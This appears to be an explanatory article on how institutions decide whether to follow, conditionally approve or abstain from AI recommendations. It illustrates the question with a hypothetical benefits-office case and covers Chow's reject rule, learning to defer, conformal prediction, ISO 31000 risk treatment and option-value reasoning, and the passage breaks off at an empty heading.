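# Rejecting, conditionally approving or abstaining from AI recommendations to reduce risk

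## From an AI recommendation to a decision, and the ways to decline

An AI recommendation is an output that proposes an action, such as stopping a payment or ordering a scan, and leaves someone else to take it. An institution's translation process is the set of steps that turn this output into a decision or an action. It can range from a committee discussing every recommendation for an hour to a script copying each one into a payment file overnight. The institution can accept the recommendation, reject it, approve it on conditions, or decline to decide. Computer scientists have worked since at least 1970 on machines that withhold an answer, and risk managers have a standard list of options that overlaps with much of this work. The practical question behind both is how much harm an institution avoids by not acting on weak evidence.

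### One payment, from output to action

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office tops up a cleaner's income by €640 a month. In March the tax authority's payroll feed shows two wages from her employer, which together exceed the earnings limit. The office's AI system recommends stopping the top-up from April. One of the two was her February wage, which her employer paid late, but the feed records only the date of each payment, not the month she worked for it.

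Her file can drop out of the process at several points. Before the system computes anything, a filter compares her file with those used to train the system and can hold it back if it looks too unfamiliar. Hers looks ordinary, so the system goes on to estimate an 83% chance that she has lost her right to the payment. The office has an abstention condition, a rule fixed in advance for when the system gives no recommendation. Under this rule, the system abstains unless its confidence in either "stop" or "continue" is at least 80%. Since 83% is above that threshold, "stop" goes to a caseworker's screen with a confidence label, a word, grade or number that shows how well supported the recommendation is.

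The caseworker can phone the employer. If she lets the stop through, a supervisor can still take it out of the April payment run, and a two-week notice period gives the cleaner time to send in a payslip. The cleaner herself has no power to decline the recommendation; all she can do is give someone else a reason to. And long before any of this, the office's managers could have decided that the system may flag missing documents but may not recommend stopping anybody's money. (They could also have wired the system straight to the payment run. The filter and the 80% rule would still operate, but nobody would phone the employer.)

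Acceptance, in this case, means that the caseworker stops the payment as recommended. Rejection means that she decides not to follow the recommendation, for example because the employer has told her that the two wages belong to different months, and the €640 goes out as before. Conditional approval is permission to act within stated limits. She might hold back half the payment for one month only, provided that the office obtains the wage slips by 20 April and pays the arrears if the slips clear the cleaner. Abstention means giving no recommendation, or taking no decision either way, because the grounds are insufficient. Referral, called deferral in machine-learning papers, is abstention that passes the case to a named person or procedure, such as the office's specialist in irregular earnings.

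### "No" and "not enough evidence to say"

On 1 April a rejection and an abstention may look the same from the outside, since €640 can arrive either way. If the office rejected the recommendation, it has found that the cleaner earns less than the limit and has no reason to reopen the case over the same payroll entry. If it abstained, it has made no finding about her earnings, and someone still ought to find out which month the pay was for.

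If an office records both rejections and abstentions as "not stopped", the records will mislead people later. Engineers who retrain the system on them will count every abstention as proof that the recommendation was wrong. A colleague who later opens the file on an undecided case may think that someone checked and cleared it.

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, make the same distinction in a proposed scheme for grading AI systems from 0 to 4. Where no suitable test exists for a quality, they enter "N/A" instead of zero, so that nobody reads a missing measurement as a failure. A system that takes unsafe actions at a rate of 20% or more gets a 0 for safety, because the evaluators have evidence that it performs badly. A benchmark that scores 0.40 or more for contamination (test material leaking into the training data)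 gets an N/A, because its results are worthless as evidence.

The distinction between rejecting and abstaining is harder to keep because a "reject option" in machine learning is an option to abstain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), uses "rejection" for cases in which a model makes no prediction. An office would call these cases undecided. If a model rejects the cleaner's case in this sense, someone else still has to decide whether she should keep her money.

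### The model, the reviewer and the institution

Hendrickx and colleagues describe how a model can decline to answer. A predictor *h* takes a case *x* and produces an answer *h(x)*, and a rejector *r* produces a number for the same case. If that number is above zero, the model outputs the answer; otherwise it outputs the symbol ∅, meaning no answer. They distinguish two reasons for outputting ∅. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot recover the right answer from the information it has, or its form is too simple to capture the real pattern. In novelty rejection, the case is too unlike anything in the training data.

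The cleaner's file is ambiguous because some people with two wages in one month did extra work and others were paid late, and the payroll feed does not separate them. More files of the same kind would not help, since none of them contains the month worked. A claimant with wages in a foreign currency would be a case of novelty if the training files had none. Which of these a rejector can catch depends on how engineers build it. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a filter that sits in front of the predictor and shares nothing with it typically catches only novelty. A rejector that uses the predictor's output can also catch ambiguity, but how well it works depends on the quality of the confidence score.

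A human reviewer can phone someone to get a fact that the file lacks, but she can decline only the recommendations that reach her. If the system wrongly recommends "continue" and the office reviews only recommendations to stop, no caseworker looks at the claim. EU law makes the power to disregard an output part of human oversight for high-risk systems, but reviewers can't use that power on cases they never see.

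An institution can decline a whole class of recommendations, either before it buys a system or after watching it run. It has information that no caseworker has, such as the share of stops that claimants overturn on appeal. The AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers both cases. Under the framework, organisations decide whether deployment should proceed, and they keep mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for disengaging a system whose results do not fit its intended use (reproduced in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, 2025). They also consider viable alternatives that use no AI (reproduced in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, 2024).

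Under the *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU institution may conclude that it cannot reduce a planned system's risks by reasonable means and has to meet its need another way. It must then also consult the EDPS. Rejecting the whole system affects every claimant, including those for whom its recommendations would have been correct.

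### Counting what declining achieves

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the office's system assesses 1,000 claims in a month. If it had to answer every one, it would be wrong on 100. With the 80% rule, it answers 800 and is wrong on 40 of those.

Coverage is the share of cases on which the system gives an answer, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered cases, here 40 of 800, or 5%. Raising the confidence threshold to 95% would normally lower both selective risk and coverage. The office can therefore learn very little from a supplier who quotes only one of the two figures.

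Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often recommendations are correct. Of 100 recommendations made with 83% confidence, about 83 should be correct. If only 60 are, the 80% rule lets through cases it was meant to stop. Even with perfect calibration, about 17 of the 100 will be wrong, including the cleaner's.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system handles in use and those it was built or tested on. Suppose nine out of ten double wages in the training files meant extra work. Then a large local employer moves its pay date, and for a while only three in ten mean extra work. Each new file looks just like the old ones, so the novelty filter passes it, and the system still reports 83%.

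That leaves the 200 unanswered claims. Fallback is what happens to a case once the system has abstained: human review, the existing practice, further tests, or nothing. If the office follows every recommendation it does receive, the overall error rate works out as

total error = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × error rate of the fallback.

If caseworkers review the 200 cases the system left unanswered and get 30 wrong, or 15%, the total error rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07. That means 70 wrong decisions instead of 100. If the office has no staff for this and keeps paying all 200 people, 90 of whom are no longer entitled to the money, the fallback's error rate is 45%. The total is then 13%, or 130 wrong decisions, which is worse than letting the system answer everything. The selective risk is 5% in both scenarios. The fallback breaks even at 60 errors, the number the system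 would have made on the same 200 cases.

This count weights all errors equally, although some do more harm than others. All 90 errors in the understaffed office are overpayments, not wrongful stops. An office might sensibly prefer 130 mistakes that mostly cost it money to 100 mistakes, many of which cost a tenant the rent. The cost rule for referral, which is part of the theory, covers how to weigh the two against the price of a caseworker's time. The total is never zero under any weighting, because even when the AI declines to answer, the money still either arrives on 1 April or doesn't.

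### Declining as a treatment of risk

Risk managers call the risk that is left over "residual risk", and they have a procedure for dealing with it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) sets out the procedure in ISO 31000, a set of guidelines that any organisation can use but none can be certified against. ISO confirmed the text in 2023 and now lists it as due for revision. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad.

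An organisation first identifies its risks, analyses them, and compares the results with criteria it set at the start. In the next step, risk treatment, it chooses a response to a risk, carries it out, checks whether it worked, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it repeats the treatment step.

ISO/IEC (2023) published ISO/IEC 23894, the AI companion to ISO 31000, for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI systems. It keeps the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds guidance specific to AI where needed. ISO/IEC stress that AI risks change over time, partly because some systems adapt in use, and suggest that people affected by automated decisions can help identify where human oversight is needed. In the benefits office, that would mean asking claimants. They also caution that many safety standards use "risk" for bad outcomes only, which causes confusion.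 For example, a manager who counts only wrongly stopped benefits as risk could think that rejecting a recommendation carries no risk, when it may mean months of overpayment.

Of the seven risk treatment options in ISO 31000, five have a close counterpart among the possible answers to a single recommendation. The two exceptions are taking more risk to pursue an opportunity and removing the source of the risk (in the office, perhaps by adding the month worked to the payroll feed). The pairing in the table is an interpretation, since ISO 31000 is not about AI recommendations. The risk here is wrongly stopping the cleaner's payment.

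| Treatment option | Way of answering the recommendation | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the risk | Rejection; for a whole class, refusal to adopt the system | The payment continues; or the system may not recommend stops |
| Change the likelihood | Abstention with referral | A specialist gets the wage slips before anyone decides |
| Change the consequences | Conditional approval | The office withholds half, for one month, and pays arrears if it was wrong |
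| Share the risk | Acceptance or conditional approval, with a contract or insurance behind it | The supplier pays part of the cost of wrongful stops |
| Retain the risk | Acceptance by informed decision | The office stops the payment, knowing that some such stops are wrong |

The table has no row for abstention without a referral or a plan to learn more. The closest option in ISO 31000 comes one step before treatment, when the organisation evaluates the risk and may decide to analyse it further. That seems right. Not knowing yet is a sound reason to look again, but someone has to do it, and the payment run can't be delayed in the meantime. The UK Government's *The Orange Book*, which gives its departments nearly the same list of options, includes contingency planning under changing the consequences. A fallback that the office has written down and staffed beforehand is such a plan.

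Shorter lists are common. EDPS and NIST both use four responses, with "mitigate" covering measures that reduce either likelihood or consequences. Combining these hides a difference that matters for the cleaner. EDPS's guidance has a grid that grades each risk by likelihood and severity, and it grades the most severe harms "very high" even when they are unlikely. If a wrongful stop can make someone lose her home, extra review that makes such stops rarer does not change the grade on this grid. Only a measure that makes the harm less severe would change it, such as a hardship payment while the case is open.

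Whatever the office chooses, ISO expects it to document the remaining risk, monitor it, and tell decision-makers and other stakeholders about it. ISO also notes that a treatment can fail to work as planned or introduce new risks, as a referral queue does once it grows longer than the notice period. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) defines this residual risk as the potential for harm that remains after appropriate measures, not harm that has already happened. It argues that whether the risk is justified depends on its size and also on who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress.

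In the benefits office, the managers accept the risk and the cleaner bears most of it. The NIST entry on residual risk, as reproduced in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, concerns the risks to those who acquire an AI system and to its end users. On a strict reading, that includes the office and the caseworker but not the cleaner. Even the cautious choice of abstaining can harm her. If the payment continues and the specialist finds in September that the wages were for extra work after all, the office may ask her to pay back five months of money.

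## Theory: when to refer a single case instead of deciding it

The benefits office's system abstains when its confidence is below 80%, but nothing so far explains why the threshold is 80%. The classic method for setting such a threshold comes from cheque processing. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published it in a 1957 paper, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, and returned to the subject in 1970. Chow was designing machines to read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. Poor printing and electrical noise blurred some of the numerals, and he considered undetected errors the most serious problem. So he let the machine reject a character instead of identifying it.

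### Chow's rule

Chow assigned a cost to every outcome, and his machine picks the option with the lowest expected cost. In the simplest version a correct answer costs 0, an error costs 1, and a referral costs *c*, some fraction of an error. Suppose the system's best answer is right with probability *p*. Giving that answer costs 1 − *p* on average, because it goes wrong with probability 1 − *p* and each error costs 1. A referral costs *c* whatever the right answer is. Answering is therefore cheaper when

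1 − *p* < *c*, or in other words *p* > 1 − *c*.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) states the rule in this form, with the case referred when the two costs are equal. Chow's version also allows a correct answer to have a cost. If a wrong answer costs *m*, a rejection *r* and a correct answer *k*, the machine answers when *p* > (*m* − *r*)/(*m* − *k*). This threshold reduces to 1 − *c* when *m* = 1, *r* = *c* and *k* = 0.

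The rule can also be used to infer from an office's threshold how it weighs referrals against errors. An office that abstains below 80% confidence is acting as if a referral were one fifth as bad as an error, whether or not it chose that ratio deliberately.

With two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least one half, so the chance of error in giving it is at most one half. Once *c* reaches one half, referring a case can't reduce the expected loss, so the system never refers. With three possible answers, the most likely one may have a probability of only one third, so the limit on *c* rises to two thirds.

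Some offices know how many cases they can review but not what a review is worth. Chow proved that for any fixed share of cases referred, the same kind of threshold gives the lowest possible error rate. If the benefits office has staff to review 200 of its 1,000 claims, it should refer the 200 claims with the lowest *p*, provided that the system's more confident answers are right more often.

All of this takes *p* as known. Chow assumed that the designer knew the statistics of the print and the noise, but he admitted that a realistic estimate of the noise is usually hard to get. Fukunaga and Kessell (1972) used his theory to estimate the error rate without looking up the correct answers. If the probabilities are right, the error rate is the average of 1 − *p* over a batch of cases. But when they had to estimate the underlying distributions from samples, this method made the error rate look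 lower than it was. Their rule of thumb for bell-shaped data was that a system needs about ten training examples per class for every feature it measures to come reasonably close to the optimum.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that applying the rule doesn't require knowing the exact value of *p*. If *c* is 0.2, a probability of 0.88 for "stop" leads to the same decision as 0.96, since both are above 0.8. They train two classifiers instead of estimating probabilities. One penalizes a wrong "stop" four times as heavily as a wrong "continue", so it recommends a stop only when the probability is above 0.8. The other has the penalties reversed and recommends a stop whenever the probability is above 0.2. The system gives their answer if they agree and refers the case if they disagree. This helps with deep neural networks, whose probability estimates can be unreliable.

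### What a referral costs

In an invented example, a wrong action costs €2,000 and a review costs €200. Then *c* is 200/2,000 = 0.10, and the system should act only when its confidence is above 0.90. This assumes reviewers never make mistakes. If they get 5% of cases wrong, each referral also adds an expected loss of 0.05 × €2,000 = €100. If a payment stays frozen during the review, the delay might do another €300 of harm.

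| What the office counts | Cost of a referral | *c* | Act when confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review alone | €200 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| The review and reviewers' errors | €300 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| The review, reviewers' errors and delay | €600 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The system was 83% confident that the cleaner had lost her right to the top-up. Under the 0.90 and 0.85 thresholds her case goes to a reviewer, and under the 0.70 threshold the office stops her payment. Her file is the same in every row, but the office acts on weaker evidence in the last one because sending a case to a reviewer has become a worse option.

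The quality of the fallback therefore helps to set the threshold, and an office can't sensibly copy a threshold from another office with faster or better reviewers. In the understaffed office, the fallback was wrong in 45% of cases. If all errors cost the same, *c* is 0.45 even though nobody spends a minute on a review, and the system should answer any claim on which its confidence is above 55%. (A referral can also turn up a new fact, such as a wage slip, and how much it is worth waiting for one is part of the theory of weak evidence.)

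The referral cost *c* can also vary from claim to claim. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) formulates Chow's rule with a cost that depends on the case, so a delay can count for more when the claimant's rent is due soon.

They also derive a rule for numerical recommendations, such as an estimate of somebody's monthly earnings. They measure harm by the square of the error. The best estimate is then the average of the possible true values, weighted by how likely each is, and its expected harm equals the variance of those values. The system should refer the case when the variance is larger than the cost of referral. Suppose the office thinks a review is as costly as a €50 error, which counts as 50² = 2,500. It can use an estimate with a standard deviation of €40, whose variance is 1,600, but should refer one with a standard deviation of €60, whose variance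 is 3,600. Since nobody usually knows the true variance, Cheng and colleagues jointly train the part of the system that estimates and the part that refers.

### When one error costs more than the other

Chow already saw that errors differ. Reading a four as an asterisk, he noted, may do less damage than reading it as a nine. In the benefits office, suppose that a wrongful denial costs €4,000, a wrongful approval €500 and a referral €300. Let *q* be the probability that the claimant is eligible. Each option then has an expected cost:

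- Deny: 4,000 × *q*, because a denial is wrong only if she is eligible.
- Approve: 500 × (1 − *q*), because an approval is wrong only if she isn't.
- Refer: 300.

Denying is cheaper than referring when 4,000*q* < 300, or *q* < 0.075. Approving is cheaper than referring when 500(1 − *q*) < 300, or *q* > 0.40. The office should refer the case when *q* is between 0.075 and 0.40.

The cleaner's *q* is 0.17. Denying her costs €680 on average and approving her costs €415, so a referral at €300 is cheapest. To deny her without a review, the office would need to be more than 92.5% sure that she is ineligible, but to approve her it would need to be only 40% sure that she is eligible. A single threshold on the system's confidence, like the office's 80%, can't meet both requirements. The office should approve a claimant with a *q* of 0.45 without a review, even though she is probably ineligible, because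 the expected cost is €275, less than the €300 for a referral.

The break-even point of one half also moves. Without the option to refer, the office would switch from denying to approving at *q* = 1/9, where 4,000*q* = 500(1 − *q*). Both options have an expected cost of about €444 there, the highest the office can face without reviewers, so a referral that costs more than €444 is never worth making.

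At the same prices, the understaffed office's 90 overpayments cost €45,000. The system would have made 60 errors, a mix of overpayments and wrongful denials. Those errors would cost €30,000 if all were overpayments, plus €3,500 for each one that was a wrongful denial instead. With five wrongful denials, the total would be €47,500, so paying everyone is cheaper despite the 30 extra errors.

The hard part is deciding what to count in the €4,000 cost of a wrongful denial. If the office counts only its own costs, say €300 to handle an appeal, then a denial never costs more than a referral and the office has no reason to refer anybody. It compares 300*q* with 500(1 − *q*) and denies everyone whose *q* is below 0.625, including people who are more likely than not to be entitled to the money. The arithmetic is still correct, but Chow's rule minimises whatever costs the office enters, so the cleaner's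 lost rent affects the decision only if the office includes it.

### Close cases and unfamiliar cases

A rule based on *p* suits ambiguity rejection, which means referring close cases such as the cleaner's double wage. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) note in *Classification with Reject Option* that wrong labels in the training data can also make answers harder to tell apart. In both situations, a well-built confidence score drops towards one half, so the threshold rule refers the case.

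Novelty rejection, which is for unfamiliar cases, can't rely on confidence alone, as Chow's machine shows. For each character, the machine calculates the probability of the observed signal if that character were on the paper, and multiplies this by how common the character is. Its confidence in the best character is that character's product divided by the sum of the products for all characters. Suppose a coffee stain passes under the reading head, and the product is 0.000099 for a four, 0.000001 for a nine and zero for everything else. Both nonzero products are tiny because a numeral would hardly ever produce this signal, but the four accounts for 99% of the sum, so the machine reads the stain as a four with 99% confidence.

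The division removes information about how small the sum is, the only information that would have revealed the stain. A novelty filter has to use that sum or some other measure of how far a case lies from the training data.

The same thing can happen in the benefits office. Suppose its system has learned from claimants earning up to €4,000 a month, and its confidence that someone has lost the right to the top-up rises smoothly with earnings, from 50% at €1,500 to 73% at €1,700 and 95% at €2,100. Then someone leaves out a decimal point, and €1,500.00 is entered as €150,000. The system extends the curve it has learned and recommends stopping the top-up with practically 100% confidence. With the correct figure, its confidence would have been 50%. In this system, confidence grows with distance from the boundary between the two answers, so the files least like those it learned from can get the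 highest scores.

Typing errors are only one source of such files. Hendrickx and colleagues also list broken sensors, inputs designed to mislead the system, gradual change in the world, and the fact that no training set contains every situation.

Recording the reason for an abstention helps because different reasons call for different remedies. If a claim is ambiguous, a phone call to the employer may be enough. If it is novel, the office may need someone who knows that kind of case, or just someone who spots a misplaced decimal point.

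### Comparing the system with the caseworker

Chow's rule, with one value of *c* for everything, treats reviewers as equally good at all cases. They aren't. Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) worked on an alternative, learning to defer, in which a system learns to compare its own likely error on a case with the human's likely error on the same case. The comparison follows from Chow's reasoning once the cost of referral can vary. If all errors cost the same, the system should refer when

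system's error probability > caseworker's error probability + price of a review,

with the price again written as a fraction of an error.

Suppose the system is 85% confident on each of two claims, so its error probability is 0.15. A review costs €200 and an error €2,000, so a review costs 0.10 of an error. The first claim involves a double wage, which caseworkers sort out by phone and get wrong only 2% of the time. Referring it costs 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12, less than 0.15, so it goes to a caseworker. The second is from a self-employed gardener with seasonal income, and caseworkers get such claims wrong 20% of the time. Referring it costs 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, so the system should decide. If the office used the caseworkers' average error rate of 11% for both claims, the referral cost *c* would be 0.21 and the system would decide both, including the double-wage claim that a phone call would probably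 have put right.

Under this rule, low confidence alone is therefore not a reason to refer a case. If the system is 60% confident about a third claim and caseworkers do no better than chance on it, referring it costs €200 and makes a wrong decision more likely.

To learn the comparison, a system needs past files for which the office knows both the right answer and what a caseworker decided. According to Charoenphakdee and colleagues, Mozannar and Sontag's method adds rejection to the model's possible outputs. In the benefits office, the model would choose among "stop", "continue" and "refer". Hendrickx and colleagues call this kind of design an integrated rejector. Its advantage is that training tunes answering and abstaining together. But nobody can separate the two parts afterwards, which makes it harder to tell a claimant why her case went to a person and her neighbour's did not.

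The need for records of caseworkers' decisions causes problems in practice. An office that has only reviewed recommendations to stop has no record of how well its caseworkers handle other recommendations. The record also goes out of date as experienced staff leave and workloads change. If the system refers twice as many claims, caseworkers have half as long for each one. Their error rates then rise, but the system keeps referring claims based on the old rates until someone retrains it.

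### An error limit from past cases

Chow's rule and learning to defer both depend on probability estimates that may be wrong. Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer developed from the late 1990s, limits the error rate without assuming the model's probabilities are accurate. It does this by comparing each new case with past cases whose answers are known.

Suppose the benefits office has set aside a calibration set of nine old claims that it did not use for training and whose correct answers it has since confirmed. It gives each pairing of a claim and an answer a strangeness score, which is the distance from the claim to the most similar training claim with that answer. With their correct answers, the nine claims score 4, 7, 9, 12, 15, 18, 22, 27 and 40.

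For each new claim, the system tests each possible answer. It first labels the claim "stop", computes the strangeness score, and counts how many of the ten claims (the nine old ones and the new one) are at least as strange. That count divided by ten is the p-value of "stop". It then does the same for "continue". The office has chosen an error limit, ε, of 20%, so the system keeps only the answers with a p-value above 0.2.

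| New claim | "Stop": score, p-value | "Continue": score, p-value | Answers kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One high, steady wage | 8, 0.8 | 31, 0.2 | "Stop" | The system recommends a stop |
| Two wages in one month | 10, 0.7 | 20, 0.4 | Both | Referral: ambiguous |
| Wages in a foreign currency | 55, 0.1 | 60, 0.1 | None | Referral: novel |

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat a single remaining answer as a prediction, two as an ambiguity rejection, and none as a novelty rejection. This interpretation depends on the measure of strangeness. If the office used one minus the system's confidence instead of distance, a claim with a wildly wrong wage would look perfectly normal if the system was 100% confident in its answer. If its confidence was split evenly between the two answers, both could be ruled out, and the empty result would indicate ambiguity rather than novelty.

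The error limit follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new claim comes from the same stream as the nine old ones, then its score with the *correct* answer attached is equally likely to take any of the ten places from least to most strange. The system drops the correct answer only when it lands in one of the two strangest places, and the chance of that is 2 in 10. The argument doesn't use the quality of the model at all. A poor model gives a poor measure of strangeness, but the correct answer still survives 80% of the time. (Ties between scores need a small random correction to make the figure exact.)

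A calibration set this small can't support a strict limit. With ten claims in the comparison, the lowest possible p-value is 0.1, so at an ε of 5% the system would never drop anything and would refer every claim. An ε of 5% requires at least 19 calibration claims, and 1% requires at least 99.

The limit is also easy to misread, because it covers all claims and the office acts only on those with a single answer left. When both answers remain, the correct one must be among them, so these claims never count as errors. When none remains, the claim always counts as one. All other errors fall on the claims the system actually decides, and Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues show that the error rate among them is

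(ε − share with no answer left) / share with one answer left.

Suppose a system with an ε of 5% processes 1,000 claims and leaves one answer on 600, both on 390 and none on 10. Of the 50 expected errors, 10 are the empty results and 40 are among the 600 decided claims, which gives those claims an error rate of 6.7%. If a weak model leaves one answer on only 100 claims and both on the other 900, all 50 errors are among those 100, so half of the system's decisions are wrong. Both systems meet the 5% limit, so a supplier could advertise either as "95% guaranteed".

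The office can estimate this figure without knowing any correct answers, since the formula uses only ε and two counts. The estimate gets noisy when ε is large and few claims keep a single answer. If the office calibrates once and then uses the same old claims for months, an unlucky set of claims affects every later decision. For this situation, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give a version with two parameters, roughly an error limit and the confidence that the limit holds. They also found that earlier papers had used several different formulas for the error rate among decided cases, none of them quite right.

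The method doesn't limit how many cases are referred to a person. In one of their tests, on a dataset of 1,055 examples called qsar-biodeg, a simple conformal system based on the nearest training example narrowed its prediction to a single answer on at most about 40% of cases, whatever the error limit. The other 60% or more would have needed a referral. On a dataset of spam emails, a different system reached very low error rates, but perhaps, as they put it, only by rejecting an unacceptable number of cases.

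The limit is also an average, so an error rate of 5% across all claimants could be 2% for people with one job and 25% for people with two. A variant called Mondrian conformal prediction calibrates each category separately and gives each its own limit. The categories can also be the correct answers, which lets the office set a stricter limit on the more serious error. For example, it could allow the system to drop "continue" for at most 1% of eligible claimants, but to drop "stop" for up to 10% of ineligible ones. Each category needs enough calibration claims of its own.

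All of these limits depend on exchangeability, the assumption that the old and new claims were equally likely to arrive in any order. This is slightly weaker than the usual assumption that all cases come independently from one distribution, but it fails when the employer moves its pay date. "Continue" is then the correct answer for many files that look like old "stop" files, and correct answers land among the strangest scores more than 20% of the time. The office can't tell from the p-values alone that this has happened. It has to build a new calibration set from recent claims, which it can't do until it finds out which of those claimants were entitled to their money.

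## Theory: whether weak evidence is a reason to wait

An AI system can also recommend changing a rule that applies to everybody. Suppose the benefits office's system has analysed several years of appeals and recommends averaging earnings over three months instead of assessing each month separately. The cleaner would then keep her top-up even though she was paid twice in March. But the office would also be slower to stop payments to people who really earn too much, and past appeals are weak evidence of which effect matters more. A caseworker can't settle this by phoning an employer. The managers have to adopt the new rule, keep the old one, or find out more first.

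Say the new rule has a 60% chance of gaining €1 million a year compared with the old one, and a 40% chance of losing €800,000 a year. The office plans five years ahead.

### A threshold fixed in advance

A cautious manager might object that 60% isn't good enough. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, turn this objection into a rule. They write Conf(*D* | *E*) for the confidence, between 0 and 1, that the evidence *E* justifies a decision *D*. The organisation acts only if

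Conf(*D* | *E*) > τ(*D*),

where τ(*D*) is a threshold that it has fixed in advance. The threshold should be higher when more is at stake and when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Srivastava and Sah don't propose any values. An organisation that falls short of its threshold can collect more evidence, add controls that compensate for the weakness, or put off the decision.

Srivastava and Sah compare Conf to "beyond reasonable doubt", the standard of evidence in a criminal trial. It is not the probability that the new rule works. In their main example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic AI system, and both measure an accuracy of 94%. Hospital A introduced the system in a randomised rollout, so it can compare results with and without it. It also logs the cases in which clinicians override the system, checks whether the system's calibration drifts, and keeps records that an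 outsider can audit. Hospital B let clinicians use the system wherever they found it helpful, and has only the accuracy figure. Only Hospital A can defend a confident decision to deploy. If Hospital B's clinicians mostly used the system on easy cases, they might have reached 94% without it.

It is less clear what Hospital B should do, because it already uses the system. Srivastava and Sah count pausing a system as a decision that also needs evidence. If B's evidence is too weak to justify either continuing or stopping, the inequality doesn't determine which to do, and B will probably carry on as before. Likewise, the benefits office would keep assessing earnings month by month, even if nobody ever showed that this was the better rule.

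The threshold can also set an end date for an approval, because evidence goes out of date as claimants, employers and the system change. Srivastava and Sah illustrate this by letting confidence shrink exponentially at a rate λ. With a starting confidence of 0.90, a threshold of 0.80 and a λ of 0.1 per year, the office would need fresh evidence after about 14 months. They caution that real evidence often loses its value suddenly. Their framework has not been tested against the results of real decisions, and it has no method yet for combining evidence about safety, fairness and value into one confidence figure.

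### Acting on the expected benefit

Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, took the opposite view about new medical treatments. He argued that a health service should choose the option with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant, and decide separately whether more research is worth its cost.

The new earnings rule has an expected benefit of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 a year, so on this view the office should adopt it. If the office keeps the old rule for five years because it isn't sure, it gives up an expected 14. The break-even probability is 8/(10 + 8), or 44%. As in Chow's rule, this threshold depends on how bad each of the two errors would be. A threshold of 95% would make sense only if the harm in a bad year were 19 times the benefit in a good year.

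Claxton argues that uncertainty matters when deciding whether to fund research. Suppose a one-year study costs 1 and settles whether the new rule helps. There is a 40% chance that the study will show the rule is harmful, in which case the office can drop it and avoid losing 32 over the next four years. The study is therefore worth 12.8 on average, far more than its cost, so Claxton advises adopting the rule and paying for the study as well.

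This depends on 60% being a fair estimate. If the AI system compared 200 possible rule changes and recommended the one with the best predicted result, that prediction is probably too high, because the best result in such a comparison is usually partly due to luck. The office can correct for this by lowering the estimate before comparing it with 44%, but it has to know how many changes the system compared. The office also has to accept that an expected benefit adds up gains and losses that fall on different people.

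### When acting is costly to undo

Claxton's two decisions are separate only if adopting the rule now doesn't limit what the office can do later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses decisions that do limit later choices. In its model, as restated in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997), someone can develop a piece of land now, develop it later, or preserve it. Development is permanent, and the benefits of each option become clear with time.

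Analysts undervalue waiting when they replace the uncertain future benefits with their averages and then pick the better option, because an owner who waits can find out what the benefits are before choosing. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, made this mistake.

Suppose the office could never undo the new rule. If it waits a year and then decides on today's evidence, it adopts the rule for four years, with an expected benefit of 4 × 2.8 = 11.2. If it learns during that year whether the rule works, it adopts the rule only if it does, and the expected benefit is 0.6 × 40 = 24, before the cost of the study. The difference of 12.8 is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It equals the value of the study in Claxton's calculation, since in both cases the office avoids four years of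 a harmful rule.

Fisher shows that this value is never negative and doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. But the office gives up the first year's benefit if it waits, so waiting isn't always best. The table compares the office's plans over five years, including the study's cost and without discounting later years.

| Plan | If the rule works (60%) | If it does harm (40%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
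| Keep the old rule, no study | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt for good, no study | 50 | −40 | 14 |
| Wait for the study, then decide | 39 | −1 | 23 |
| Adopt now, review after the study; reversal is free | 49 | −9 | 25.8 |
| Adopt now, review after the study; reversal costs 10 | 49 | −19 | 21.8 |

Reversal costs might include retraining staff, changing the software again, and compensating claimants who had planned around the new rule. Adopting now brings in an expected 2.8 in the first year but has a 40% chance of needing a reversal. Waiting is therefore better if a reversal costs more than 2.8/0.4 = 7.

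*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes this kind of precaution as a premium for keeping the status quo and staying flexible while information comes in. The office's premium is the 2.8. But waiting can also do permanent harm, for example if tenants lose their homes during the extra year under the old rule. If that harm adds an average of 2, the premium rises to 4.8, and waiting is better only when the loss from a reversal exceeds 12.

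A low chance of success can also make waiting better, even if a reversal is free. At a 40% chance, adopting with a review yields 14.2 and waiting yields 15. By Claxton's method, too, the office should keep the old rule for now because the new one has a negative expected benefit, but it should still pay for the study.

### When adoption gets in the way of the study

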